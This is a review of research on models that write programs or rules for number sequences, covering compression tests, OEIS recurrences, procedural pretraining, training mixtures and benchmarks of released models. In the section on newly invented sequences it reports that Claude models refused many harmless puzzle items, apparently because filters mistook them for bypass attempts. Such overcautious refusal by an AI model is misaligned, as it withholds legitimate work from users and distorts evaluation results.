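Each test had 1,280 sequences, so the gain on audio is about 28 sequences, only one of which can be credited to running the code. On generated sequences, the model lost about 137. The researchers attribute the loss partly to the many training tokens used for comments. They also note that the model trained only on correct programs, so it had no examples of recovering from a mistake. The comments may also have given the model little useful information. In the researchers' printed example, each comment shows only the first two and last two numbers of a sequence, so it would not reveal a wrong number in the middle.

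### Programs that training almost never contained

A sampled program has at most five fixed lists of 25 numbers, or 125 freely chosen values. Yoran and colleagues point out that such a program cannot output more than 125 random numbers, though it can output longer sequences by repeating or transforming earlier parts. The programs in the training data therefore cannot produce most patternless sequences of 128 numbers, even though the researchers wanted every sequence to have some chance of appearing.

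However, the limit is only three numbers short of the full sequence, and some real sequences can get around it. DNA has so few symbols that a program could usually store 125 letters and copy the other three from a matching run elsewhere in the sequence, but SeqCoder still scored 0.0% on DNA.

Programs near the limit are also extremely rare. Even when the sampler starts from five fixed lists, it gives each list the full 25 numbers only about once in 4 million (21⁵) draws. A training set of 1 million pairs almost certainly contains no such program.

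Sequences of 64 numbers are well within the limit, since a program can store them in three lists. But programs that only store that many numbers are uncommon in training. If the sampler chooses each of the three kinds of initiator equally often, only about 1% of its programs start from three or more fixed lists and nothing else. That is about 10,000 examples in the largest training set and about 100 in the smallest, before accounting for those the sampler then modifies. A patternless sequence of 16 numbers needs only one list, and about 7% of programs start from a single fixed list. These proportions fit the results well, as accuracy fell with length and rose with the number of training pairs.

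The poor scores at length 64 therefore seem to result from a density shift, in which a kind of program that was rare in training is the usual kind in the test. Real data may also be harder because sound waves often contain runs such as 249, 252, 254, 255, 254, which resemble a range without being one, and a model trained on exact ranges might try to write them as ranges. The researchers do not report testing SeqCoder on 64 random numbers, which would help to distinguish the two causes. If it failed on those too, the problem would be copying long lists, whatever their source.

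### Whether a short program exists

A model can fail to compress a sequence because no short program for it exists in any language, because none exists in the DSL, or because one exists but the model did not find it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an accuracy score does not show which one applies.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so one can only look for the shortest program one can find. On sequences of 128 numbers, gzip enlarged three of the five types of real data, namely 16-bit audio, MFCC and DNA. This is weak evidence that they lack structure, since gzip adds a header and checksum of 18 bytes, which is 14% of a 128-byte sequence. When gzip compressed each megabyte as a whole, it reduced 16-bit audio to 92% of its size, 8-bit audio to 40%, MFCC to 90%, DNA to 71% and text to 36%. The best compressors known reduce a gigabyte of the same Wikipedia text to about 11% of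 its size.

A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original data, so short programs exist for large amounts of text. But a good decompressor is much longer than 128 bytes, so including it reduces the total length only when thousands of sequences share it. A single excerpt may have no short program, even if it comes from material that compresses well.

#### Noise and the limits of the DSL

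Much of the structure in real data is also approximate. When d'Ascoli and colleagues added random noise to each term, of about 10% of its size, the accuracy of their model for decimal numbers fell from 43.3% to 0.9%. Training on equally noisy sequences brought it back to 31.9%, because the model only had to predict the terms that the underlying rule would give next. A program for the KoLMogorov Test also has to reproduce the noise, which takes extra bits to store.

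The number of bits a program takes depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a sequence of 60 numbers rises by 2 at each step, with 0, 1 or 2 added to each number at random. The raw sequence takes 480 bits, but an ideal code needs only about 120, with 24 for the range and 1.6 for each random addition. The obvious program in the DSL adds a fixed list of 60 small numbers to a range. Each listed number takes 8 bits, however small it is, so the program takes more than 500 bits and is longer than the raw sequence.

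The DSL does have a shorter program for this sequence, but it is not obvious. For any three values between 0 and 2, some number below 105 leaves those values as remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 7. For instance, 50 leaves 2, 0 and 1. A program of roughly 270 bits can therefore store 20 such numbers and recover all 60 random additions by taking remainders. Random sampling would hardly ever produce such a program, so a model trained on the samples would be unlikely to learn to write one. The example also shows that it is hard to establish that a language has no short program for a sequence.

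#### Failures to find a program

Each generated sequence comes from a program that is known to produce it, so every failure is due to the model, including those on the 7.5% of sequences that SeqCoder-8B got wrong. Yoran and colleagues found that SeqCoder-1.5B failed more often as programs or sequences grew longer.

SeqCoder's wrong answers on real sequences of 64 numbers are also failures of the model, since three fixed lists could reproduce any such sequence. A model that always wrote those lists would have 100% accuracy and a compression rate slightly above 1, so accuracy at this length mostly measures whether a model can copy numbers into a program. SeqCoder's low score shows that it copies unfamiliar sequences unreliably. The score is weak evidence of whether it can find patterns in real data, because the DSL may be able to express hardly any patterns worth finding there.

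Yoran and colleagues suggest several ways to improve transfer, including reinforcement learning that favours short programs, training on easier examples before harder ones, and mixing examples from different domains. They also suggest removing generated sequences that are easy to tell apart from real ones. This could make the training data more like the test data, but it would not give the DSL a more compact way to store noise.

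### Recurrences and the OEIS

A better test of pattern-finding would use sequences known to follow rules but not produced by the generator. d'Ascoli and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with the formula-writing model described earlier. They trained the model, a Transformer with 8 layers in each of its two halves, on sequences from random recurrences, then tested it on the 10,000 "easy" sequences from the OEIS.

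The model received the first 15 or 25 terms and generated ten formulas. The system kept the formula that best reproduced those terms. This formula counted as correct if it predicted the following terms almost exactly.

The researchers compared this model with a second Transformer that predicted the next terms directly, without writing a formula. They also tested two functions from Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program. FindLinearRecurrence looks for rules that multiply earlier terms by constants and add the results, while FindSequenceFunction looks for a formula that gives each term from its position n.

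| Method | Next term, from 15 terms | Next ten terms, from 15 terms | Next term, from 25 terms | Next ten terms, from 25 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula-writing model | 33.4% | 19.2% | 34.5% | 21.3% |
| Term-predicting model | 53.1% | 27.4% | 54.9% | 29.5% |
| FindLinearRecurrence | 17.4% | 14.8% | 21.2% | 19.5% |
| FindSequenceFunction | 17.1% | 12.0% | 8.1% | 7.2% |

For about a fifth of the sequences, the formula-writing model found a rule that held for ten more terms. This is far below the 78.4% it scored on new sequences from its own generator, but it does show transfer, because a stored list cannot be used to predict new terms.

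Some of its formulas look nothing like the official definition. One OEIS sequence gives the largest product obtainable from positive whole numbers that add up to n. It begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18, 27. The model's language has no operation for finding a maximum over many products, but the model wrote

uₙ = uₙ₋₁ + uₙ₋₃ − (uₙ₋₁ mod uₙ₋₃),

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. To get the term after 9, for instance, one adds 9 and 4 and subtracts the remainder 1, which gives 12. The formula is correct for the whole sequence, not just for the terms the model saw.

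The formula-writing model had a modest lead over older methods. With 25 terms, FindLinearRecurrence, which needs no training, came within 2 points of it. Many of the sequences that the model solved may therefore follow simple linear rules, which its generator produces in large numbers. The model's lead was larger with 15 terms. Solving directly for a linear rule that reaches r terms back generally takes 2r terms, whereas a trained model can guess a common rule from fewer.

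#### Why transfer was better

The OEIS test items were much closer to the training data than audio or DNA was. People add sequences to the OEIS because they find them interesting, and the "easy" label means that some logic determines the next term. That logic is often a recurrence, so the generator could have produced the required formula. The audio excerpts were not selected for following any such logic.

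The formulas were also short. A model can write a recurrence in a few symbols, while a program that lists 64 numbers verbatim requires it to copy every one correctly. The formula-writing system could also discard candidates that did not fit the visible terms. A similar check would have caught SeqCoder's wrong programs, but it would have helped only if SeqCoder had made several attempts and one was right.

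d'Ascoli and colleagues trained each model on at least 1.25 billion equations (250 rounds of 5 million), more than a thousand times the size of SeqCoder's largest training set. The two studies also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell how much each difference affected the results. Researchers could learn more by training a SeqCoder model on recurrences and testing it on the OEIS, or by training the formula-writing model on as few examples as SeqCoder had.

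d'Ascoli and colleagues expected their model to fail on sequences that its generator could not produce, and the better result does not show otherwise. Some of the OEIS sequences the model missed, such as the primes, had no suitable formula in the generator's language. For others, a formula existed but the model did not find it. The researchers don't report how many failures were of each kind.

### Prediction transfers further than program writing

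D'Ascoli and colleagues compared a model that writes a formula for a sequence with one that predicts its terms directly. The formula-writing model scored higher on integer sequences from their own generator, at 78.4% against 70.3%. On OEIS sequences, when both models were given 15 terms and had to predict ten, it scored 19.2% against 27.4%. The researchers attribute its lower score on the OEIS to the many sequences there that have no formula in the model's language.

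A similar difference appeared when only the constants changed. The models for decimal numbers had been trained on formulas with whole-number constants from −10 to 10 and a few special values such as π. The test allowed any decimal constant in that range and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1% of the true value. The formula-writing model's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 42.1%, because it had to approximate each new constant with the symbols it had. The term-predicting model's accuracy stayed at about 60%.

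The KoLMogorov Test (Yoran et al.) used its 1.5-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to make the predictions for its arithmetic-coding baseline. The model's predictions compressed 8-bit audio to 32% of its raw size, but it wrote correct programs for fewer than 0.1% of the same sequences. It could evidently use regularities in the sound that it could not express as a program, or that the DSL could not express concisely.

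Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A predictor gets credit for every number it makes more likely, but a program scores nothing if it gets even one number wrong. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each of 128 numbers right, it gets the whole list right only 2% of the time.

Later work supports the view that prediction transfers fairly readily from artificial to real data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that models trained only on the output of random computations could predict sequences from other sources without further training, and that larger models did this better. The paper extends this result to real-world data, and also reports that models pre-trained this way learned faster and generalised better when fine-tuned on real data.

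*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed generator with one that learns. Two networks start from random weights. One writes programs for a simple universal machine, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The program-writing network receives more reward when learning from an output would move the predictor's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. This favours patterns just beyond what the predictor has mastered. The researchers considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can produce those by inserting random bytes.

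As Cowsik and colleagues trained the predictor with more computation, its error on real text, images, speech, music and DNA fell along smooth curves, which were broadly similar for all of these except DNA. A predictor trained on programs from a fixed distribution over the same language improved much more slowly. Being able to generate every computable pattern was therefore not enough, and how often different patterns appeared also mattered a great deal. The networks never trained on real data, although the researchers used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

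## Mixing training sources

Yoran and colleagues trained their SeqCoder models on the output of a single generator. They suggest that future models could learn from several domains with different patterns and operations, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other tasks, most of which don't establish why a mixture helped.

One possible reason is that combining DSL programs with the recurrences of d'Ascoli and colleagues trains the model on both ranges and Fibonacci-like sequences, so fewer test patterns are new to it. Under the theory described earlier, if four families each supply a quarter of the training data, the failure rate on any one of them can be at most four times the average over the mixture. This guarantee does not cover a family that is absent from the training data.

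Mixing might also lead a model to learn a more general method. A model trained on only one generator can rely on shortcuts that work only there, such as treating every steady rise as a range. If a second generator produces sequences that rise steadily only at first, that shortcut makes the model less accurate. Training would then favour a method that works for both, such as checking a guess against the later terms, which could help even with a family absent from training.

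The mixture may instead help only because it contains more examples. SeqCoder did better on short audio sequences when Yoran and colleagues raised the number of training pairs from 10,000 to 100,000, all from the same generator. A second generator that doubled the data might bring a similar gain, whatever patterns it produced.

Coverage helps only with patterns that somebody thought to include in the training data, while a more general method could help with unseen ones.

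### How to tell the reasons apart

A suitable experiment would give every model the same amount of training, leave out one family at a time, and compare models trained on a mixture of the other families with models trained on only one. Suppose there are four families: recurrences, DSL programs, cellular automata (rows or grids of cells that change according to their neighbours) and random programs on a universal machine. The table shows one round, in which recurrences are left out of training and used as the test.

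| Training data | Tokens | What the score on recurrences would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| One of the other three families (three models) | 1 billion | the best transfer from a single source |
| The same single families, with more data | 2 billion | the effect of more data alone |
| The other three families, mixed | 1 billion | a more general method, if the score beats all three single-source models |
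| All four families, mixed | 1 billion | the effect of coverage, if the score rises further |
| Recurrences alone | 1 billion | how hard recurrences are for a model trained on them |

Researchers would then repeat the round with each of the other families as the test.

All the programs would have to be in one language, such as Python. Otherwise a model that had never trained on recurrences might fail only because it lacked the vocabulary to write one. The families also overlap, so the test should exclude recurrences that have a short program in another family. For example, the sequence 5, 8, 11, 14 fits the recurrence "previous term plus 3" but is also a range in the DSL.

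Even if the three-family mixture clearly performs best, the reason could be coverage on a finer scale. Some recurrences may resemble DSL outputs and others automata, and a model trained on both would solve some of each. Researchers could check this by listing which recurrences each model solves. If the mixture mostly solves recurrences that at least one single-source model also solves, coverage is the more likely explanation.

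With a fixed training budget, each family in a mixture gets fewer examples, which can hurt performance. Ma and Anand's grid models, for instance, got worse as reducible programs replaced irreducible ones. But the benefits of variety can outweigh this loss, since Voigt and colleagues got their best worst-case results by giving every function in their grammar an equal chance of selection.

### Procedural pretraining

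In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on procedural data, the output of simple explicit algorithms, before training them on anything else. Their sources included copying, reversing, sorting and deduplicating random sequences; simulating a stack; matching nested brackets; and Rule 110, a cellular automaton on a row of binary cells.

In the first experiments, the researchers trained a two-layer Transformer on one source and then on one algorithmic task, with ten runs for each combination. Different sources improved different skills. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on looking up a value in a list of 30 labelled items, while Rule 110 helped with adding numbers written in reverse digit order. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence of the best source removed the gain without changing the number of tokens, so the benefit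 came from the structure of the sequences.

The researchers then mixed two procedural tasks while holding the total number of procedural tokens fixed. SET removes duplicates from a sequence, and UNION joins two sequences and removes duplicates from the result. After this stage, the models trained on Java code or Wikipedia text. Many of the mixtures led to better next-token prediction than either task alone, on both code and text. Because the token total was fixed, extra procedural data cannot explain this. But the two tasks are similar, since UNION does the same as SET when one of its sequences is empty. The result is therefore weak evidence about mixing sources as different as recurrences and interleaved lists.

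#### Combining layers

Jiang and colleagues also combined training sources by building one model from parts of two trained ones. A Transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers took the attention layers from a model trained on SET and the MLP layers from one trained on Rule 110, then trained the combined model on each task. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

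| Layers kept from procedural pretraining | Look-up | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| SET, all | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 | 52.6 |
| SET, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Rule 110, all | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Rule 110, MLP only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
| SET attention and Rule 110 MLP | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

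The combined model averaged 89.3%, against 57.4% without procedural pretraining, but most of that gain came from the SET attention layers, which reached 80.6% alone. Nearly all of the remaining gain is in reversed addition, where the SET layers alone had lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 54.4%, so the second source mainly restored accuracy that the first had reduced. The combined model also drew on two pretraining runs, so this comparison doesn't hold the pretraining budget fixed.

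These experiments measure next-token prediction and accuracy on algorithmic tasks, not whether a model can write programs for sequences. The models also trained on each algorithmic task before the test, so the tasks were not unseen patterns. A follow-up comes somewhat closer to testing program writing. After procedural pretraining and training on code, a 124-million-parameter model solved some short Python exercises described in words, while the same model without procedural pretraining solved none in up to 80 attempts.

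#### How complex the source should be

A generator's complexity also affects how well its patterns transfer. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) uses a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next state from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Every training sequence uses a different network, so a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. This task is more like finding the rule of a number sequence than sorting or removing duplicates is.

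The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 6% lower than in models that skipped the first stage. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on web text, even when the web text had almost ten times as many tokens. Results on program writing were weaker. First-attempt accuracy on a set of Python exercises improved, but the gain was not statistically significant, and an older bracket-language source did about as well when the models had more attempts.

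To vary complexity, Lee and colleagues sorted the automata's output by how far gzip could compress it. The best training data for web text compressed to 50% or more of their original size, while the best for code were more regular and compressed to 30–40%. Code itself was also more compressible than web text, shrinking to 32% compared with 60–70%. The researchers propose matching the generator's complexity to that of the target data.

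This is plausible, but the evidence covers very few kinds of target. The gzip ratio also depends on the amount of data compressed at once. Yoran and colleagues found that gzip compressed long sequences better than short ones, so a match in ratio is meaningful only between sequences of similar length.

More expressive generators were not always better. Automata with two states continued to help as the number of tokens grew, while those with ten or fifteen states stopped bringing further gains. Lee and colleagues suggest that random sampling from a larger space of rules finds fewer useful ones. Since the complexity of an unseen pattern isn't known in advance, a mixture of simple and complex rules would be a reasonable hedge, but the researchers compared the levels of complexity separately.

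### Reward training on many kinds of problem

Reinforcement learning offers more direct tests, because programs can generate problems of many kinds and check the answers. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such programs, which they call environments. The tasks include sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding antiderivatives. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. The training setup was otherwise identical.

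For all four models, accuracy on the 50 unseen environments improved as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why training on one was worse. The experiment can't fully determine whether the models learned a more general method or benefited from training on environments closer to the test ones, because the researchers chose the test environments at random, and 256 training environments are much more likely than four to include one similar to any given test environment.

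The environments also became harder as the models improved. Once a model solved 90% of the hardest problems in an environment, the next level opened. After 400 training steps, the models had reached levels between 0 and 12, depending on the environment. Drawing problems evenly from levels 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results. A mixture of sequence generators would probably need similar adjustment, because a program with five operations may be trivial in one sequence family and far too hard in another.

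Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 environments, which raised its average score across six benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continued training on the original data raised the average by 0.5 points and used more than three times the computation. But during the reward training the models worked out each answer without running code, so they were learning to solve problems directly rather than to write programs that solve them.

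#### Transfer between domains

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used over 100 generators to train a 3-billion-parameter model. When they trained it on some tasks in a domain and tested it on another task from the same domain, accuracy rose by between 2.0 points (in the domain they call cognition) and 11.7 points (in algebra). They also trained models on one domain and tested them on others. The table gives some of the results.

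| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Games | ARC puzzles | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Some of the large gains may come from learning the answer format. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and the researchers attribute part of the rapid early improvement to it. A model that gives correct answers in the wrong format would presumably score near zero before training and much higher afterwards. A control model rewarded only for format would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

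The ARC puzzles are the closest to programming by example, because the model has to infer a rule from pairs of grids. Training on algebra or games did not improve results on them. The losses are small and the starting score was low, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it does not suggest that practice in other domains improves rule-finding. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), which compares ways of choosing training problems, also reports that results on deductive tasks (applying given rules) were only weakly related to results on inductive ones (inferring rules from cases). A training mixture that makes a model better at applying rules may therefore not help it find them.

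#### When mixing hurts

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and in combination. Their results can be arranged as a small version of the leave-one-out experiment. The last two columns of the table show models whose reinforcement learning did not include the test domain.

| Test domain | Before training | Best single other domain | Both other domains mixed |
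|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.5% | 29.5% (puzzles) | 32.1% |
| Puzzles | 9.1% | 22.6% (code) | 25.3% |
| Code | 67.5% | 71.4% (puzzles) | 44.9% |

In two of the three cases, the mixture did slightly better than the best single source. In the third, code, it did far worse than either source alone, and worse than no training. The training budgets were unequal, as the single-domain runs made 12 passes over the mathematics data, 15 over the code and 25 over the puzzles. This makes the small gains hard to interpret, but the loss on code is too large to ignore.

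The model may not have lost that much programming ability. Li and colleagues tested one puzzle-trained model on the same Python exercises with three different prompt templates, the standard text placed around each question, and it scored 3.0%, 51.8% and 64.4%. A model that has shifted towards answering in the format used for mathematics and puzzles could fail coding tests for similar reasons. Adding code to the training mixture restored the coding score to about 74%, a figure calculated from the reported averages.

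Mixing also lowered puzzle scores. A model trained only on puzzles scored 62.0%, compared with 49.7% for one trained on all three domains. By contrast, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports only small interference between domains, and mutual benefits among those that need a lot of reasoning. How much mixing hurts performance seems to depend on the data and the training setup.

Mixing can also have almost no effect. *MindTopo* (2026) trained five models on spatial puzzles, leaving one of five tasks out of each model's training. On 3D mazes, which none of the models trained on, they scored between 18.6% and 20.3%, close to the score before training.

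#### Evidence for a more general method

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that an added training source can change a model's method. The model receives the code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. In the original training set, different inputs could give the same output. For example, a function that replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5 turns both 27 and 72 into 22.

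A model can solve such a problem by derivation (working backwards through the function) or by enumeration (guessing whole inputs and checking them). On new functions of the kind used in training, the model was about 90% accurate and used derivation in 85% of its answers. On the three hardest test sets, it used derivation in less than 50% of its answers. It was only 6% accurate on functions that change the length of the string, which none of the training functions did.

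Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mix of the original tasks and tasks with one-to-one functions, where each output has exactly one possible input. On the harder tests, this model used derivation almost twice as often as the first and was much more accurate, especially on the length-changing functions. Pang and Wang think that certainty about each step made derivation more rewarding during training. Better coverage of the test is an unlikely explanation, because the added tasks require a single answer and so resemble the test less than the original tasks do. The added tasks were also not clearly harder than the original ones.

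The tasks used only artificial string functions, and the prompt contained the function's code, so the model did not have to infer a rule from data. The experiment still suggests that a family of sequences may be worth adding to a sequence model's training data because it rewards a useful procedure, such as comparing successive differences, even if its sequences look nothing like the target.

### Moving the training data towards the target

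Another option is to adapt the model to a known target instead of trying to cover every unknown pattern. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, did this for lists of numbers, text editing and line drawings. They started with a few dozen to a few hundred seed problems and prompted a language model to write similar programs and inputs. They ran the programs to get the outputs and fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open code model, on the results.

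In their text-editing test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of problems when its seeds came from the same collection as the test, and 59% when they came from a different and generally easier collection. Both versions of the model were tested on problems from the same collection, so the difficulty of the test cannot explain the gap. The experiments used to draw a boundary around familiar arithmetic programs did not include this comparison.

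To narrow the gap, Li and Ellis used problems from the target collection without their solutions:

1. Fine-tune the model on programs generated from the seeds.
2. Sample many programs for each target problem.
3. Run the programs and keep those that reproduce the given outputs.
4. Add the successful programs to the seeds and start again.

This raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points or more in all three domains. For drawings that needed longer programs than those in training, it almost tripled the number of problems solved. But the adapted model never solved problems that were very different from the ones the original model could sometimes solve, though a model trained on the right kind of program could.

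Like reinforcement learning, the procedure trains the model only on its own successes, so problems it almost never solves provide almost no training examples. Li and Ellis suggest adding problems of intermediate difficulty, which is similar to how a few solved combinations let Qu's models start learning.

### A self-learning loop on the OEIS

In *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022), Gauthier and colleagues applied a similar idea to number sequences, starting without any solved examples. Their system first builds random programs in a small language and checks whether their outputs appear in the OEIS. For each sequence it finds, it keeps the smallest program. A neural network then learns to take a target sequence and a partly built program and predict the next step in building it. The network guides the next round of search, which finds more programs to train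 on.

The loop found programs for 27,987 sequences, about 8% of the 351,663 entries in the database in March 2022. A later version, described in *Alien Coding* (2023), treats the task as translation from sequences into programs. It found programs for more than 78,000 sequences in 190 rounds. It also trains on programs that miss their intended sequence but generate another one in the OEIS.

This loop avoids a weakness of random generators by training on patterns that people found interesting enough to record. The mix of patterns shifts as it solves more of them, and no one has to design a separate generator for each family. But the language and the early random searches still influence which sequences it reaches first.

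#### What these successes measure

The OEIS was the target throughout, and each solved sequence went into the next round's training data together with its program, so these totals don't measure performance on unseen patterns. By the end, a model that writes the right program for one of the 27,987 sequences may be reproducing a training example. The same applies to the adapted models of Li and Ellis, which had trained on solutions to problems from the test collection. Their higher accuracy shows that adaptation works, but the collection is no longer out of distribution for them.

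The loop's first solution to a sequence is more informative, because the network has not yet trained on that sequence's program and may have generalised from others. It may instead have found the program by luck among a very large number of attempts, or by slightly changing the program for a related sequence. A comparison with random search using the same number of attempts would show how much the network contributed.

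To measure generalisation properly, researchers would have to set some OEIS sequences aside before the loop begins. The loop could not search for programs that generate these sequences, or keep any it found by chance. A random selection would still leave close relatives in training, since the database contains many sequences that differ only by a shift or a constant factor. Setting aside entire families would be a stricter test.

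The programs also need checking on terms that the search did not use. In *Sequencelib*, Moreira and Stubbs (2026) translated programs from Gauthier and colleagues' work into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their system proved over 1.6 million statements about individual terms of more than 25,000 OEIS sequences, or roughly 64 per sequence. Each proof confirms that a program gives the listed value at one position. This rules out a calculation error there, but the program could still follow a different rule that departs from the true sequence later.

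## Tests of released models

The training data of most released models is private, so a test can show what a model can do but not whether the pattern was new to it. A model that writes the right program may have inferred the rule, recognised the sequence or trained on thousands of similar ones. A failure doesn't show that the pattern was new either, because models also fail on familiar patterns.

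Researchers can limit how much a model can answer from memory by inventing test items, using sequences published after the model's training ended, or removing names and descriptions that reveal the answer. These steps make it less likely that the model has seen the exact item, but they cannot establish that its training data lacked that kind of pattern.

### Recent models on newly invented sequences

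The best evidence on recent models comes from a test that Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built from newly invented rules. Each item goes through four steps:

1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model, invents a rule in words. For example, "the first letter of each element's chemical symbol" gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N.
2. The same model carries out the rule several times. The item survives only if the results mostly agree.
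3. The visible part of the sequence grows until no rule of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c would be too few, because "write the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then every letter twice" continues with d.
4. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, receives the visible terms and, if necessary, a hint such as "chemical elements". If it can then produce the next terms, the item counts as certified.

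The fourth step also measures difficulty in bits. The difficulty of an item is the number of bits needed to encode the shortest hint that works, given the visible terms, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the small model used. The easiest items need no hint. This measure doesn't depend on how well strong models do, so it can rank items that none of them solves.

Of 151 invented items, 107 passed the second step, 71 the third and 51 the fourth. Hernández-Orallo gave twelve models three attempts at each item and counted an attempt as correct only if all of the next five terms were right. The table gives some of the scores on the 71 items.

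| Model | Average of three attempts | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 67.6% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, with fallback | 57.3% | 62.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.3% | 63.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback | 52.1% | 56.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.9% | 35.2% | 28.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |

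With only 71 items, the sampling error is about 6 points, so the order of the top five means little. The newest of these models came out in September 2026.

The Claude scores are particularly hard to interpret. Several of the models refused many items, and Hernández-Orallo guesses that their safety filters misclassified the cryptic strings as attempts to bypass the filters. In the "fallback" versions, another model answers the refused requests. It supplied roughly two fifths of the replies credited to Fable 5.1. Remaining refusals and answers that hit the length limit counted as failures.

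Without the fallback, Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts. In the attempts it completed, it got 86% of the terms right before its first mistake, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol across all its attempts. But the refusals were mostly on hard items. Among the certified items, those that at least one Claude model refused had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 bits for the rest. The 86% is therefore too high, and the 52.1% in the table is probably too low.

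Some apparent failures may also be errors in the answer key, which Gemini 3.6 Flash produced. Repeating a calculation with the same model won't catch a mistake the model makes every time. Certification by a second model gives some protection, but 20 of the 71 items were never certified.

#### What made the items hard

Accuracy fell steadily with difficulty. According to the curve fitted to the certified items, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly continues more than two thirds of sequences below 129 bits and less than one third of those above 190 bits. Only 10 items were above 190 bits, so the upper end of the curve is a rough estimate.

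Most of the rules combined stored knowledge, such as the list of chemical elements, with operations such as reversing or interleaving. For GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy fell as the requested number of operations rose (rank correlation −0.57), but it had almost no relation to the number of facts the rule drew on (+0.05). This fits the experiments on composition, in which models that knew every operation still failed on deeper combinations. The models had to output the terms themselves, so the correlation doesn't show whether they had trouble finding the rules or applying them. A model that found a rule with six operations might still make a mistake applying it, which it could avoid by writing and running a program.

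The sequences were new, but a language model composed them from common knowledge, and other language models have learned much the same material. The results are therefore best read as a test of new combinations of familiar parts. The strongest models did far better than small ones but still failed on about two items in five.

Verbatim programs are again a problem when a test asks for a program instead of a continuation. Hernández-Orallo describes another test from 2026, SuperARC, in which language models mostly could not give a real pattern for a sequence and returned the equivalent of a command to print it. GPT-4o did much the same in the KoLMogorov Test.

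### Programs from examples

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, November 2026) reports the newest results on program writing. Chan and Cotterell tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on CodeARC, a benchmark in which models infer Python functions from their behaviour without seeing the code or any description. Wei, Suresh and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,114 functions (*CodeARC*, 2025).

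In the original test, a model starts with ten input-output pairs from a hidden function. It can choose more inputs and see the function's output for each, up to 30 pairs in total. It can also submit a program to a checker, which looks for an input where the program's output differs from the function's. The model can use the checker twice.

This set-up catches programs that fit the examples but follow the wrong rule. The first programs written by OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced all ten initial pairs in 67.6% of cases, but they also passed the checker in only 38.9% of cases. So in almost three in ten cases, the program matched every example the model had seen but was still wrong.

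#### Choosing the next question

Chan and Cotterell wanted to make better use of the questions. Their method samples many programs from the model and groups those that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs. It then uses a question to get the hidden function's output on the input that should best distinguish the groups, and discards programs that give a different output. It stops when one group holds more than half of the remaining probability.

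They also proved a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the model initially gives the correct behaviour a probability p of at most one half, and every answer carries at least γ bits of information. The number of questions is then at most

(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p)), rounded down, plus 1.

An answer gives at least one bit of information if the method gave every possible output a probability of at most one half. At that rate, a behaviour with an initial probability of one in a thousand takes at most 9 questions, and one in a million takes at most 19. So in principle, a rule that is very unfamiliar to the model can take only a few more questions than a familiar one.

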